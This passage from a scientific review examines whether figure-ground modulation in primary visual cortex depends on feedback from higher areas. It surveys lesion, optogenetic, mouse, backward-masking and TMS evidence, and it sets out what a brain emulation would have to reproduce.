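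Some macaque recordings raise a more basic doubt about whether V1 has a centre signal at all. The enhancement appeared when the patch of texture was about the size of a receptive field, roughly one degree, and the experimenters concluded that the neurons were responding to a nearby border. If that is true in general, there is no centre signal for feedback to explain. This is hard to reconcile with Lamme's 1995 recordings, in which he found enhancement across the whole of a much larger square. It is also hard to reconcile with the lesion result, because if edge and centre enhancement were both border detection, removing the higher areas should have affected them in much the same way.

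### Switching off higher areas for a while

Experiments that temporarily shut down a patch of cortex, by cooling it or injecting a drug that inhibits its neurons, have given mixed results.

Cooling MT alters figure-ground signals in V1, V2 and V3. But Hupé, James and colleagues (2001) found in *Feedback connections act on the early part of the responses* that the effect starts early. It can begin within about 10 milliseconds of the first visual response. The figures in these experiments also differed from their backgrounds more in contrast than in texture, so a neuron needed less information from distant parts of the picture. MT feedback evidently reaches V1 quickly and strengthens its responses. This is a different phenomenon from enhancement at the centre of a textured square, which starts several tens of milliseconds later.

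V2 sends more feedback to V1 than any other area does. Hupé and colleagues (2001), in *Response modulations by static texture surround in area V1*, injected an inhibitory drug into V2 while recording from 70 V1 neurons in three anaesthetised macaques. They showed a single bar in the receptive field, alone or surrounded by other bars. Inactivating V2 reduced the response to the single bar in about a tenth of the neurons but did not change the influence of the surrounding bars. A review from the same year, *The role of feedback connections in shaping the responses*, compared these results with those from MT. It proposed that feedback amplifies a neuron's response to what is in its receptive field, and that surround effects arise when this amplification combines with signals from horizontal connections.

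The V2 result is weaker evidence against Lamme than it looks, because the animals were anaesthetised. The enhancement at the centre of a figure is absent under anaesthesia, so silencing V2 could not have abolished it. Shorter-range interactions, between neurons whose receptive fields overlap or lie close together, do survive anaesthesia. Hupé's experiment shows that some of these do not need V2, which agrees with the survival of the edge signal after the lesion.

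Later work suggests that even the short-range interactions depend on V2 to some extent. In *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex*, Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues (2018) used optogenetics, a method of controlling neurons with light. They made V2 cells in marmosets, which are small monkeys, produce a light-sensitive protein that silences neurons, then shone a laser only on V1, where the axons of those cells end. This blocked V2's input to V1 without shutting down V2 itself, whereas cooling or drugs silence a whole area and can affect V1 by indirect routes.

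The anaesthetised marmosets were shown moving stripes in patches of various sizes. A V1 neuron usually responds more as the patch grows, up to a certain size, and then less as the patch spreads into the surrounding region, which suppresses the response. Of 67 neurons from three animals, 41 changed their responses when the laser was on. In the 33 neurons in the main analysis, the patch size that evoked the largest response grew from an average of 1.27 degrees to 1.83 degrees. Responses fell by 32% for a patch that just filled the receptive field and rose by 29% for a slightly larger one. Suppression by the near surround dropped from 0.21 to almost zero, on an index where 0 means no suppression and 1 means complete suppression.

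Suppression from the far surround remained at 0.58. Nurminen and colleagues attribute this to feedback from V3 and MT, which they did not manipulate and which reaches farther across V1 than feedback from V2. If so, the pattern fits the lesion result fairly well. V2, which the lesion spared, would help compare neighbouring parts of the picture, and the areas beyond it would supply the wider context that a neuron at the centre of a large figure needs. But this infers how figures enhance responses from how stripes suppress them, and nobody can check that inference in an anaesthetised animal.

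In the closest equivalent in awake monkeys, Klink (2017) stimulated V1 or V4 with weak electrical currents during a texture-segregation task. In either area, a pulse caused brief excitation at the electrode, followed by inhibition. Stimulating V1 produced both effects in V4 as well. Stimulating V4 caused little excitation in V1 but did cause a delayed suppression in the late part of its response, which was stronger for neurons that represented the figure than for those that represented the background. The most natural explanation is that V4 normally helps to sustain the late response to figures, although an artificial pulse might also make feedback axons behave in ways they ordinarily do not.

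Feedback from V4 to V1 also carries attentional signals. In *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation*, silencing the V4 axons in V1 reduced the responses of single V1 neurons while monkeys attended to part of the screen. Some of the late response that depends on V4 may therefore reflect attention rather than figure-ground modulation.

### What the delay can settle

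Both sides have appealed to timing. Researchers first took the late onset of FGM as a sign that it came from higher areas, but the speed of feedback axons complicates this inference. Lamme thinks the information must cross 20 millimetres of cortex. A signal takes about 57 milliseconds to travel that far along horizontal axons, at 0.35 metres per second, but only about 6 milliseconds along feedback axons, at 3.5 metres per second.

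In the recordings so far, the figure signal begins about 30 to 80 milliseconds after a neuron's first response. A signal travelling along horizontal axons would arrive at about that time. One round trip through a higher area would probably be too fast, even with a few milliseconds added for each synapse, and the MT experiments confirm that feedback can act almost at once. If the centre signal comes from feedback, either the higher areas take time to identify the figure or activity goes round the loop more than once. Both are plausible. The delay alone slightly favours horizontal connections, but the lesion evidence counts against them.

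*Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground* uses the speed of surround suppression as evidence against feedback. The suppression can reach a V1 neuron even before the excitation from the neuron's own receptive field, and it appears in the thalamus too early for the cortex to have caused it. Blocking inhibition within the cortex hardly reduces the suppression either. These are good reasons to think that some surround effects need no feedback, but they concern the beginning of the response, and the disputed signal starts tens of milliseconds later.

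### Silencing the visual cortex of mice

Optogenetics works best in mice, and a group in Amsterdam used it to test whether FGM depends on higher areas and whether the animal needs FGM. In *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice* (Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), mice licked a left or right spout to report where a figure was, and a correct lick earned a drop of water or milk. According to *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, which reanalyses the data, the figure was a patch of stripes that differed from the background in orientation, phase (the stripes had the same tilt but were shifted sideways) or texture. As in Lamme's experiments, the contents of the receptive field stayed the same.

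To find out when the mice needed V1, the experimenters silenced it with light at different delays after the picture appeared. When the delay was long enough, V1 gave its first response as usual and lost only its later activity, but the mice still had difficulty locating the figures. In an easier control task, where the figure stood out by contrast alone, the mice needed less of V1's response. The early burst therefore evidently carried usable information to the rest of the brain, and silencing V1 late did not simply blind or distract the mice. The light itself did not cause the difficulty either, since blue light in the cortex had no effect on accuracy in mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein, according to the exchange with reviewers of *Involvement of superior colliculus in complex figure detection of mice*.

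Silencing V1 late removes all of its late activity, and figure-ground modulation is only a small part of that. Textured figures are also harder to find than contrasting ones, and a hard task might need information from V1 for longer, whether or not that information concerns figures. The experiment shows that the late phase of the response matters for finding textured figures, but not that the difference between figure and background is what matters. A press release from the institute, carried by Medical Xpress (2021), includes a quotation about being able to "render objects invisible". That claim goes even further beyond the evidence, because a mouse that licks the wrong spout has shown only that it could not do the task.

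The second experiment tested feedback directly. Kirchberger and colleagues silenced the mouse's higher visual areas, where neurons also fired more for figures, and FGM in V1 became weaker. Unlike the monkey lesion, the silencing was temporary, so they could compare trials with and without it in the same animal. FGM did not vanish, perhaps because the light used for silencing missed some of the higher areas, or because part of the signal arises inside V1.

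It helps that they measured V1 neurons instead of relying on behaviour. Goldbach, Akitake and colleagues, in *Performance in even a simple perceptual task*, found that mice need their secondary visual areas even to notice an increase in contrast. If the only evidence had been that silencing those areas made the mice worse at finding figures, the cause could have been lost feedback, a broken route between V1 and the muscles, or something else.

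Kirchberger and colleagues also traced part of the circuit. Most neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, which excite others and send signals to other areas. Interneurons act locally and mostly inhibit. One type, somatostatin cells, inhibits pyramidal cells, and another, VIP cells, inhibits somatostatin cells. Figures made VIP cells more active than backgrounds did and made somatostatin cells less active. The sequence would be:

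1. Signals from higher areas excite VIP cells in the part of V1 that represents the figure.
2. The VIP cells inhibit nearby somatostatin cells.
3. The pyramidal cells there receive less inhibition, and fire more.

This is called disinhibition, and it explains how a feedback signal could strengthen a response to the lines in a receptive field without creating a response where there are none. When the experimenters silenced VIP cells, FGM weakened again, so these cells contribute to the signal. Feedback may also interact with horizontal connections at the somatostatin cells. *Orientation-tuned surround-suppression is strongest within perceived 3D surfaces* discusses the possibility that horizontal axons excite these cells and so cause suppression between neurons with similar orientation preferences, while feedback prevents the suppression from spreading between surfaces.

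### How far mice resemble monkeys

The mouse results fill a gap in the monkey work if mice and monkeys separate figures from backgrounds in the same way. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* (Luongo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives strong reasons to doubt that they do.

They trained mice to touch the side of a screen that contained a figure. In every display the figure and background moved back and forth in opposite directions, which makes a figure obvious to people regardless of its texture. In the first version, the figure's stripes were at right angles to the background's. In the second, the stripes had the same orientation but were out of phase. In the third, the figure and background were both irregular patterns with statistics like those of natural scenes, so only the motion distinguished them. Guessing would give 50% correct.

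| Display | Mice, after training | Fall in accuracy when mice met new patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes at right angles | 88% after 7 days | 2.5% |
| Stripes out of step | 77% after 9 days | 6.6% |
| Natural-looking texture | 71% after 13 days | 20.6% |

Two macaques scored above 90% on all three in their first session.

Luongo and colleagues then trained mice on the hardest version by changing the display gradually over 26 sessions, and three out of four learned it. But they averaged only 60% on seven new textures. They still scored 87% on the old ones when the experimenters stopped the motion, which left almost nothing to mark the figure. They had memorised which pattern went with which side. Macaques did badly without the motion, as expected if they had been using it. Mouse lemurs, which are small primates, coped with new textures, while treeshrews, which are not primates, failed like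 the mice.

Luongo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the neurons. They could work out where a striped figure was from activity in V1 and two higher areas, but not where a natural-looking one was, and they found no single neurons that signalled figures regardless of texture. A purely feedforward network could account for both the behaviour and the recordings.

This limits what we can conclude from Kirchberger's experiments but does not overturn them. Lamme's square has lines at right angles to those around it, and mice handle that display well. A feedforward network can reproduce mouse behaviour, but this shows only that feedback is not needed in principle, and silencing higher areas still weakens FGM in real mice. Mice appear to lack a signal for figures in general. In monkeys, FGM follows the arrangement of surfaces across many cues, which was the main reason for connecting it with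 seeing. The mouse signal may be closer to a comparison of textures, so a result about its source may not apply to the monkey signal.

In practice, the division between edge and centre that the lesion revealed in monkeys is also much harder to draw in mice. A mouse V1 receptive field can be 15 degrees across, against about one degree in a macaque, so a figure on a screen is only a few receptive fields wide, and its centre is always close to its edge on that scale.

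In another set of mouse experiments, a plain grey disk covered the receptive field, so the only pattern was outside it, and V1 neurons still responded. In *Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1*, these responses began late, were strongest in the layers of V1 that receive feedback, and strongly involved VIP cells. They were larger when the disk looked like an object in front of the pattern than when it looked like a hole, which suggests a figure signal. But mouse neurons also respond when the grey region is 90 degrees across, and when the pattern around it could not plausibly continue behind it. Such responses might represent the grey surface itself, filled in by information travelling inwards from its edges, which can happen without the surface being a figure. They might also represent a mismatch between what the brain predicted and what it received. Neurons in the thalamus fire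 less to the same displays, so the extra activity must arise in the cortex, but whether it comes from feedback, horizontal connections or both is still open.

### Brighter figures or darker backgrounds

FGM could arise because something raises the response to the figure, or because something lowers the response to the background. Poort, Self and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Segregation Causes Early Figure Enhancement and Later Ground Suppression*, separated the two in monkeys by adding a display with no figure, only uniform texture. If U is a neuron's firing rate for that display, the difference between figure (F) and background (G) splits into two parts:

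F − G = (F − U) + (U − G)

The difference between a neuron's responses to figure and background can be split into figure enhancement and ground suppression, both measured against its response to uniform texture. Suppose a neuron fires at 45 spikes per second for the figure and 30 for the background. The difference is all enhancement if the neuron fires at 30 for uniform texture, and all suppression if it fires at 45. The FGM index is 0.2 in both cases, so a model could match the index with the wrong mechanism.

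Poort and colleagues found that figure enhancement came before ground suppression in V1 and V4. How strongly a neuron showed one did not predict how strongly it showed the other, so the two probably have partly separate causes. The flow of current through the layers of V1 suggested that feedback contributes to both, because the layers where feedback axons end received stronger input for figures and weaker input for backgrounds. This evidence is only circumstantial, since other connections end in those layers too.

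Size also complicates the interpretation, because in most experiments the figure is smaller than the background, and a large expanse of uniform texture suppresses V1 neurons whether or not the brain treats it as background. *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds* made the two regions equal in size and used symmetry, closure or convexity to determine which one looked like the figure. Neurons in V1 and V4 still fired more for the figure. Suppression by a large surround therefore cannot explain the whole effect, though it could explain much of it in the older displays.

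### The component an emulation would have to show

The evidence differs a good deal between the three components of FGM:

| Component | Where and how to measure it | Evidence that it needs higher areas |
|---|---|---|
| Edge enhancement | Receptive field just inside the border, compared with uniform texture | Weak. It survived the lesion in monkeys, though V2 may contribute |
| Centre enhancement | Receptive field well inside the figure, compared with uniform texture | Fairly strong. The lesion abolished it, and disturbing V4 reduces the late response to figures |
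| Ground suppression | Receptive field on the background, compared with uniform texture | Indirect. It comes from the pattern of input across layers |

Centre enhancement is the late V1 signal to look for in an emulation. The edge signal would be an odd sign of experience, because it is so similar to the short-range interactions between V1 neurons that persist under anaesthesia. A supporter of RPT could still claim it, since RPT also counts horizontal loops as recurrent. Ground suppression may need feedback, but at present finding it in an emulation would be little evidence of loops between areas.

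Centre enhancement in an emulation would not be enough to show that the signal depends on feedback, since feedforward models can also produce figure signals. The modellers would have to switch off the emulated areas beyond V2 and check that the enhancement disappears at the centre of a large figure, while the first response and the edge signal remain. In an emulated monkey, this would repeat the lesion experiment without the damage and the months of adaptation, and the modellers could limit it to the feedback axons and to any period they chose. If the centre signal survived, the emulation would be producing it by a mechanism that the monkey apparently does not use.

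In an emulated mouse, by contrast, silencing either the higher areas or the VIP cells should weaken FGM but need not abolish it. Mice, unlike macaques, also fail to pick out moving figures in textures they have never seen, and the emulation should fail too. If it succeeded, it would be a less accurate emulation, even though it segmented figures better than a real mouse.

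## What backward masking does to the late signal and to seeing

Switching off higher areas can show where the late signal comes from, but not whether an animal needs it to see. Backward masking comes closer to testing that need, because it hides a figure from a viewer whose brain is intact.

The timing of the late signal suggests when a mask should work. The mask's input takes the same route to V1 as the figure's, so it arrives later by roughly the SOA. If the late signal starts 50 milliseconds after a neuron's first response to the figure, a mask with a shorter SOA than that will reach the neuron before the late signal starts, while a mask with a longer SOA will leave the signal some time to develop.

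### Masked figures in monkeys

Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (2002), in *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1*, recorded from awake macaques that had to detect textured figures. A mask followed each figure within a tenth of a second. When a pattern mask appeared about 50 milliseconds or less after the figure appeared, the monkeys performed at chance and figure-ground modulation (FGM) was absent. Both recovered at longer delays. The first burst of firing still reflected the tilt of the segments at every delay. A uniform mask affected neither FGM nor performance.

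The uniform mask controls for the figure's short time on the screen. The figure appeared only briefly with either kind of mask, but only the patterned mask abolished FGM, so the pattern itself must have been responsible.

Lamme and his colleagues concluded that the pattern mask interrupts the exchange of signals between V1 and higher areas. Their recordings support this only in combination with earlier evidence that FGM needs feedback. The survival of the first burst is limited evidence, because at an SOA of 50 milliseconds the mask's signals reach V1 when the burst is largely over, so the burst would survive however the mask worked. The better evidence is that FGM and performance recovered at about the same SOA, although many signals that a mask disturbs would also recover as the SOA grows.

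Masks can also impair judgements about the features themselves. In *Population responses in V1 encodes stimulus visibility in backward masking*, Dennis, Edelman-Klapper and colleagues trained monkeys to discriminate the orientation of masked targets and imaged V1 with a voltage-sensitive dye. The monkeys were slower and less accurate at short SOAs, and the response of V1 as a whole reflected how visible the target was. So although single neurons still signal orientation, the animal may not be able to use that information.

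### Signals at the human scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, tracking brain activity from one millisecond to the next but locating it only roughly. In *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex* (2007), Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme used EEG to compare responses to textured squares that people could see with responses to squares hidden by a mask. According to the summary in *Object Substitution Masking in Schizophrenia*, both evoked strong activity on the two sides of the head before 110 milliseconds. Between 110 and 140 milliseconds, activity at the back of the head appeared only when there was no effective mask.

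*The spatiotemporal profile of cortical processing leading up to visual perception* (Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme, 2008) examined which parts of the cortical response predict how well people detect masked figures. Nineteen psychology students each completed 1,152 trials. A texture appeared for 100 milliseconds, with a square in it on half the trials, and a pattern mask followed for 17, 33 or 50 milliseconds. The students pressed one button if they saw no square. If they saw one, they pressed one of three other buttons, depending on how strong it looked.

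The experimenters then subtracted the response to plain texture from the response to texture with a square. The line segments and masks were the same on average, so the remaining signal reflected the figure. It first peaked at 121 milliseconds, over the parietal cortex on both sides. Students with a larger first peak were no better at detecting squares. A second peak came at 160 milliseconds, over the visual cortex, and was larger in students who detected more squares. Most of the later peaks, which alternated between the front and back of the head, also correlated with detection.

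This fits Lamme's theory, but the evidence is weaker than the monkey recordings. It comes from comparing students with one another, not seen squares with unseen ones, so a more attentive student could have had both a larger signal and a better score. The scores also correlated with some activity at the moment the texture appeared, before it could have affected the brain. Fahrenfort and colleagues suggest that this reflects attention or chance. In addition, the signal at 160 milliseconds was by far the most consistent across students. Noisier signals, such as the one at 121 milliseconds, tend to correlate less with other measures.

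The timing is another problem, because the mask appeared at 100 milliseconds and took at least another 40 or 50 to reach the cortex. Much of the signal that peaked at 160 milliseconds had probably formed before the mask could disturb it. The signal may show how well each student's brain had separated the square from the background by the time the mask reached the cortex.

### Masks that appear together with the target

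Object-substitution masking allows a fairer comparison. Several items appear at once, with four small dots around the target. People see the target if everything disappears together, but often miss it if the dots stay on alone. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* points out that the mask has no separate onset, so a burst of activity from its onset cannot suppress the target.

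Boehler, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2008), in *Rapid recurrent processing gates awareness in primary visual cortex*, used this method with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head and locates activity better than EEG. They adjusted the task for each person until the mask hid the target on about half the trials, then compared those trials with the rest.

V1 activity was enhanced between about 100 and 120 milliseconds when people detected the target, but not when they missed it. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* puts this enhancement about 27 milliseconds after the first V1 signals and 11 milliseconds after the first signals from areas beyond V1, as one would expect of rapid feedback. Attention had a separate effect, at about 220 milliseconds according to *Behavior in Oblivion*, and the early enhancement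 occurred regardless of where people were attending.

This is the best human evidence from masking that late V1 activity correlates with seeing, because each person served as their own comparison. But the targets were not textured figures, so the enhancement is not FGM as Lamme measured it. The enhancement might also depend on the brain's state just before the display, which varies from trial to trial.

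Researchers disagree about whether object-substitution masking needs feedback. Di Lollo (2014), in *Reentrant processing mediates object substitution masking*, criticises a feedforward account in which people miss the target because it has already degraded by the time their attention reaches it. Boehler's result makes this account less likely, since V1 activity already differed between detected and missed targets about 100 milliseconds before attention affected it. Behavioural evidence also suggests that the feedforward sweep survives masking. Crouzet, Overgaard and Busch (2014), in *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking*, reasoned that eye movements triggered before feedback begins should be immune to masking, and found that the fastest ones were.

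### Early and late masks

More recent work has extended the method from simple shapes to photographs. In *The representational nature of spatio-temporal recurrent processing in visual object recognition*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2024) showed people 24 pictures of everyday objects. A mask followed after either 17 milliseconds, early enough to interfere with recurrent processing, or 600 milliseconds, when most of that processing should be over. The team recorded EEG from 31 people and fMRI from 27, and trained a program to identify from the recordings which of two objects a person had been shown, with 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

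With either mask, the program's accuracy began to rise about 70 milliseconds after the picture appeared. From 110 to 560 milliseconds, accuracy was lower with the early mask. From about 120 milliseconds, a program trained on one masking condition did much worse when tested on the other, so the early mask changed the pattern of activity as well as making the objects harder to decode. In the fMRI data, the early mask reduced accuracy both in V1, V2 and V3 combined and in a higher area that responds to objects.

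A weaker signal could explain some of this. The published version, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025), addresses this by reporting that the program could still identify objects reliably within the early-mask condition. It also acknowledges that its interpretation assumes masks mainly disrupt recurrent processing. The study is therefore not independent evidence for that assumption, but it does show that the division at around 100 milliseconds also holds for natural images.

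### Interrupted feedback or inhibition by the mask

Stephen Macknik and Susana Martinez-Conde reject the assumption. In *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* (2008), they argue that masks work through lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. Many V1 neurons fire a burst when a stimulus appears and another when it disappears. On this account, backward masking hides the target by suppressing the second burst, which they call the after-discharge.

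Their main evidence concerns timing. If the target lasts for d milliseconds and the mask for m, the time between the end of the target and the end of the mask is

stimulus termination asynchrony (STA) = SOA + m − d

In an earlier experiment, Macknik and Livingstone varied the durations while 25 people judged which of two bars was longer. The SOA at which masking was strongest changed with the durations, but the STA stayed at about 100 milliseconds. In monkeys, a 100-millisecond mask suppressed the after-discharge at an SOA of 100 milliseconds when the target lasted 100 milliseconds, and at an SOA of 500 milliseconds when the target lasted 500, so the STA was 100 milliseconds in both cases. Macknik and Martinez-Conde argue that feedback triggered by the target's onset could not produce this pattern, because higher areas have no advance information about when the target will disappear.

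This is good evidence that after-discharges are responses to the end of the target, but FGM is not an after-discharge. It appears about 100 milliseconds after the onset of a figure even when the figure stays on the screen. Subtracting the response to background from the response to figure should also remove most of any after-discharge, since the same segments disappear from the receptive field in both conditions. A person also has plenty of time to see a bar that stays on for half a second, so suppressing its after-discharge might change how clear or how long it seems, but can hardly prevent the person from having seen it.

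Macknik and Martinez-Conde also cite evidence that small eye movements could create an apparent figure signal by moving a neuron's receptive field across the border. This might explain why the signal disappears for hidden figures, if monkeys look towards the figures they can see. But eye movements in response to a picture usually take more than 100 milliseconds to begin, so such movements probably don't cause the first part of FGM.

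Lateral inhibition could still explain masking even if the after-discharge is irrelevant. A pattern mask could suppress V1 neurons so strongly that figure and background evoke the same response. Macknik and Martinez-Conde hold that masks act through their edges, which can also explain why a uniform mask is harmless. Models without feedback from higher areas can also produce masking, including the one in Supèr and Romeo's *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition*.

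A study of metacontrast masking, in which the mask surrounds the target without covering it, counts against inhibition between edges as the explanation for masking. When two surfaces meet, the brain normally treats the border as belonging to the one in front. *Border-ownership reversals determine the strength of metacontrast masking* (2026) compared masks whose contours next to the target were closely matched. Masking was stronger when the target's borders came to belong to the mask than when they did not. Inhibition that depended only on the contours should have been about equally strong in both cases. The result suggests that masking depends partly on how the brain assigns figures and backgrounds, though it does not show where in the brain this happens.

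An experiment with mice gives some support to each side. In *Backward masking in mice requires visual cortex* (2024), Gale, Strawder and colleagues trained mice to report the location of a briefly shown patch of stripes. According to a summary by the Tiny Blue Dot foundation, a mask hid the stripes at an SOA of 17 milliseconds, but the mice could find them again at SOAs above 50 milliseconds. Silencing visual cortex with light eliminated the masking effect. The 2021 preprint reports that silencing visual cortex can itself lower performance, so the silencing that eliminated masking presumably left enough of V1's first response to the stripes for the mice to act on.

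If so, the mice could locate the stripes without V1's later activity, and the mask impaired their performance by adding activity of its own. This counts against the idea that masks always work by depriving V1 of feedback. But it does not contradict Lamme's results, because finding a patch of stripes does not require separating a textured surface from a textured background. Kirchberger's mice needed V1 for longer when figures differed from the background only in texture.

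Masks probably interfere with vision in more than one way, and the evidence that they interrupt feedback to V1 is mostly indirect. Recording from the feedback axons during masking would test this much more directly.

### Seeing and discriminating fail together

Fleming's objection to masking, that it reduces performance as well as visibility, applies to most of these experiments. Lamme's monkeys could not say whether they saw anything, so their failure to detect the figure was used as the measure of not seeing it. In the human version of the mouse study, which had 16 participants according to Peter Kim's account for the Allen Institute, people's reports of visibility closely followed their performance.

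The effect on performance also depends on difficulty. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025), masks lowered people's accuracy on images that alterations had made hard to recognise, but had no significant effect on easier ones. A mask that doesn't affect performance may therefore still have disrupted recurrent processing that the task did not require.

In two other studies, cutting late processing short seems to have impaired something more specific than visibility. In *Backward masking implicates cortico-cortical recurrent processes in convex figure context effects*, Peterson and Campbell (2023) showed people rows of black and white regions, alternately convex (bulging outwards) and concave (curving inwards), for 100 milliseconds. Participants reported their first impression, with no right or wrong answer. Without a mask, the convex regions look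 like figures more often when there are eight regions than when there are two.

| SOA | Convex regions look like figures, eight regions | Same, two regions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 57% | 53% |
| 150 ms | 60% | 52% |
| 200 ms | 71% | 55% |

At the shortest stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), the number of regions had no significant effect on which ones looked like figures. The effect took just as long to emerge in narrower displays. This suggests that it depends on feedback between areas, since signals on slow horizontal axons would have had a shorter distance to travel and should have produced it sooner. People still seem to have seen the regions, although the mask had weakened the wider scene's influence on which ones looked like figures. This fits the view that late activity organises what people see, but a supporter of recurrent processing theory (RPT) can reply that some recurrent processing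 was already complete by 100 milliseconds.

In *Neural limits of temporal feature binding in human visual cortex*, Schönemann, Merkel and colleagues (2026) had people watch alternating combinations of colour and tilt, with the colour and the tilted pattern in different places, and say which colour went with which tilt. In one participant, MEG showed activity in V1 and V2 at around 60 milliseconds, in higher areas at around 85, and in V1 and V2 again at around 115. Across all 45 people recorded, this second response in V1 and V2 came at roughly 120 milliseconds. Accuracy fell to chance when each new combination arrived before the second response to the previous one had ended, much as if the new combination had masked the previous one.

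But the participants could probably still see the colours and tilts, since people can match the two at much faster rates when both are in the same place. They lost the ability to match features across space. Late activity in V1 and V2 can therefore matter for a judgement even when the features remain visible. If an emulation lost this activity under masking and failed the task as a result, the failure would not show that it had lost an experience.

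### The pattern an emulation would have to reproduce

For an emulated macaque, the results of Lamme and his colleagues set the basic target:

| Display | First response to the segments | Late figure signal | Finding the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | Present | Present | Above chance |
| Pattern mask, SOA up to about 50 ms | Present | Absent | At chance |
| Pattern mask, longer SOA | Present | Returns | Recovers |
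| Uniform mask, same SOAs | Present | Present | Above chance |

When modellers compute FGM under masking, they should use the same mask after figure and background. Total firing would be a misleading measure because it includes responses to the mask and to the target's disappearance. Modellers should also test many SOAs between 0 and 100 milliseconds, since a model could match the brain at 20 and 100 milliseconds but recover much too early or too late in between.

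The curve relating seeing to SOA depends on the mask. With the pattern mask, seeing improves as the SOA grows. With metacontrast masks, masking is usually strongest at an SOA between 20 and 100 milliseconds and weaker on either side, according to *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* (2025). An emulation that reproduced both curves without adjustment between them would be more convincing than one that reproduced only one, especially if the modellers had not fitted it to either.

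Modellers could also vary how long the figure stays on while keeping the SOA fixed. If the figure signal depends on feedback triggered by the figure's onset, the SOA at which it recovers should stay roughly the same. If it depends on the figure's disappearance, as Macknik and Martinez-Conde's account implies, that SOA should shift. The same experiment in the original animal would show which result the emulation should give. They could then trace the feedback signals in the emulation through each trial to see whether the mask stops them or whether V1 neurons stop responding to them.

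An emulation of a particular person should meet a stricter standard. Among Schönemann and colleagues' participants, the peak of the second response in V1 and V2 ranged from just under 100 milliseconds to about 150, but in any one person it varied by only about 5 milliseconds across alternation rates. An emulation that peaked at 120 milliseconds would be typical of the group but could be 30 milliseconds too early for the person it is meant to copy.

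## What magnetic stimulation of early visual cortex does to seeing

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) acts on the cortex almost at once, whereas the signal from a visual mask has to pass through the eye and the thalamus before it affects V1. TMS therefore gives experimenters more direct control over when they disturb V1. If seeing depends on late V1 activity, a pulse that arrives after the feedforward sweep should still make people miss a stimulus. It does, but researchers disagree about which activity the pulse disrupts and whether it impairs only conscious vision.

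### How experimenters interpret the delay

The coil's magnetic field lasts about 0.3 milliseconds and induces an electric field in the cortex. According to *Visual masking by transcranial magnetic stimulation in the first 80 milliseconds* (Kammer, 2008), this field excites some neurons and inhibits others, both under the coil and in more distant areas. Vahe Amassian and colleagues first showed the effect on vision in 1989 by flashing three faint letters on a screen and then delivering a strong pulse over the back of the head. The pulse interfered with reading when it came between about 60 and 120 milliseconds after the letters appeared. At 100 milliseconds, people could not identify any of the letters.

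The first signals from a picture pass through V1 about 40 to 80 milliseconds after it appears. Experimenters therefore usually assume that a pulse at about 60 milliseconds disrupts the feedforward sweep and that a pulse at about 100 disrupts feedback. *Feedforward and quick recurrent processes in early visual cortex* (2012) proposes that Amassian's single window contains feedforward processing in its first part and recurrent processing in its second.

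In practice, it is hard to disrupt feedback to V1 without also disrupting feedforward activity. Kammer estimates that a strong pulse can affect the cortex for 40 to 100 milliseconds, so a pulse at 60 milliseconds may still be disrupting V1 when feedback arrives. A pulse at 100 milliseconds is easier to interpret because it cannot undo what V1 has already passed on. But V1 neurons keep sending signals forward as long as they fire, so even a late pulse disrupts some feedforward activity.

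The interpretation would be safer if pulses suppressed vision in two distinct periods with a gap between them. Some experimenters have found an additional early period, at SOAs of about 20 to 40 milliseconds, but Kammer's review shows that this finding is unreliable. One group saw the early period in some participants but found other periods instead in later experiments. In two other studies, stronger pulses only widened the main window. Kammer suggests that V1 may lie closer to the skull in the people who show the early effect.

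### Pulses to V5 and V1

A pulse can also make people see a flash of light that is not there, known as a phosphene. When experimenters stimulate the motion area MT, usually called V5 in humans, people often see a moving phosphene. In 2001 Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh used phosphenes to study feedback without any input from the eye. They gave V5 a pulse strong enough to cause a moving phosphene and V1 a pulse too weak to cause one. *Why is “blindsight” blind?* (Silvanto, 2015) reports that the V1 pulse degraded the phosphene's motion if it came 10 to 40 milliseconds after the V5 pulse, but had no effect if it came first.

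Silvanto, Cowey and colleagues (2005), in *Striate cortex (V1) activity gates awareness of motion*, reversed the pulse strengths. They now gave a V5 pulse too weak to cause a phosphene, then a strong V1 pulse 10 to 50 milliseconds later. People saw a phosphene with the motion and shape of their usual V5 phosphenes. When both pulses were weak, they saw nothing. Silvanto and colleagues concluded that V5 influences the content of V1's activity through feedback, but that V1 determines whether the person becomes aware of it.

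These are probably the best TMS results in favour of feedback to V1. The activity begins in V5, so the V1 pulse cannot work by blocking signals on their way from the eye. But the second result has another possible explanation. A strong V1 pulse also sends activity forward to V5, where the weak pulse may have left neurons close to firing. If so, V5 could have produced the phosphene once it received enough input, and V1 would only have supplied that input.

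Another 2005 experiment, by Silvanto, Nilli Lavie and Walsh, used real motion on a screen. Pulses over V1 and V2 made the motion harder to detect when they came about 40 or 80 milliseconds after it ended, and pulses over V5 did so at a time in between. One would expect this order if signals travelled from V1 to V5 and back.

### Separating surfaces from borders

The experiment by Wokke and colleagues requires people to separate a figure from its background, unlike seeing phosphenes or detecting simple motion. Its display is the closest in this research to Lamme's textured square. Random black and white dots filled the screen and stayed still except for 33 milliseconds, when they all moved. In the homogeneous display, they moved in the same direction. In the frame display, a square ring of dots moved differently from the dots inside and outside it, so people saw a frame hovering in front of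 a background. In the stack display, the ring, its interior and the background all moved in different directions, which looked like a small square on top of a larger one.

Frames and stacks have borders in the same places, with the same difference in motion across them. A person can therefore tell either one from the homogeneous display by detecting borders, but to tell a stack from a frame they must work out whether the interior is a separate surface or part of the background.

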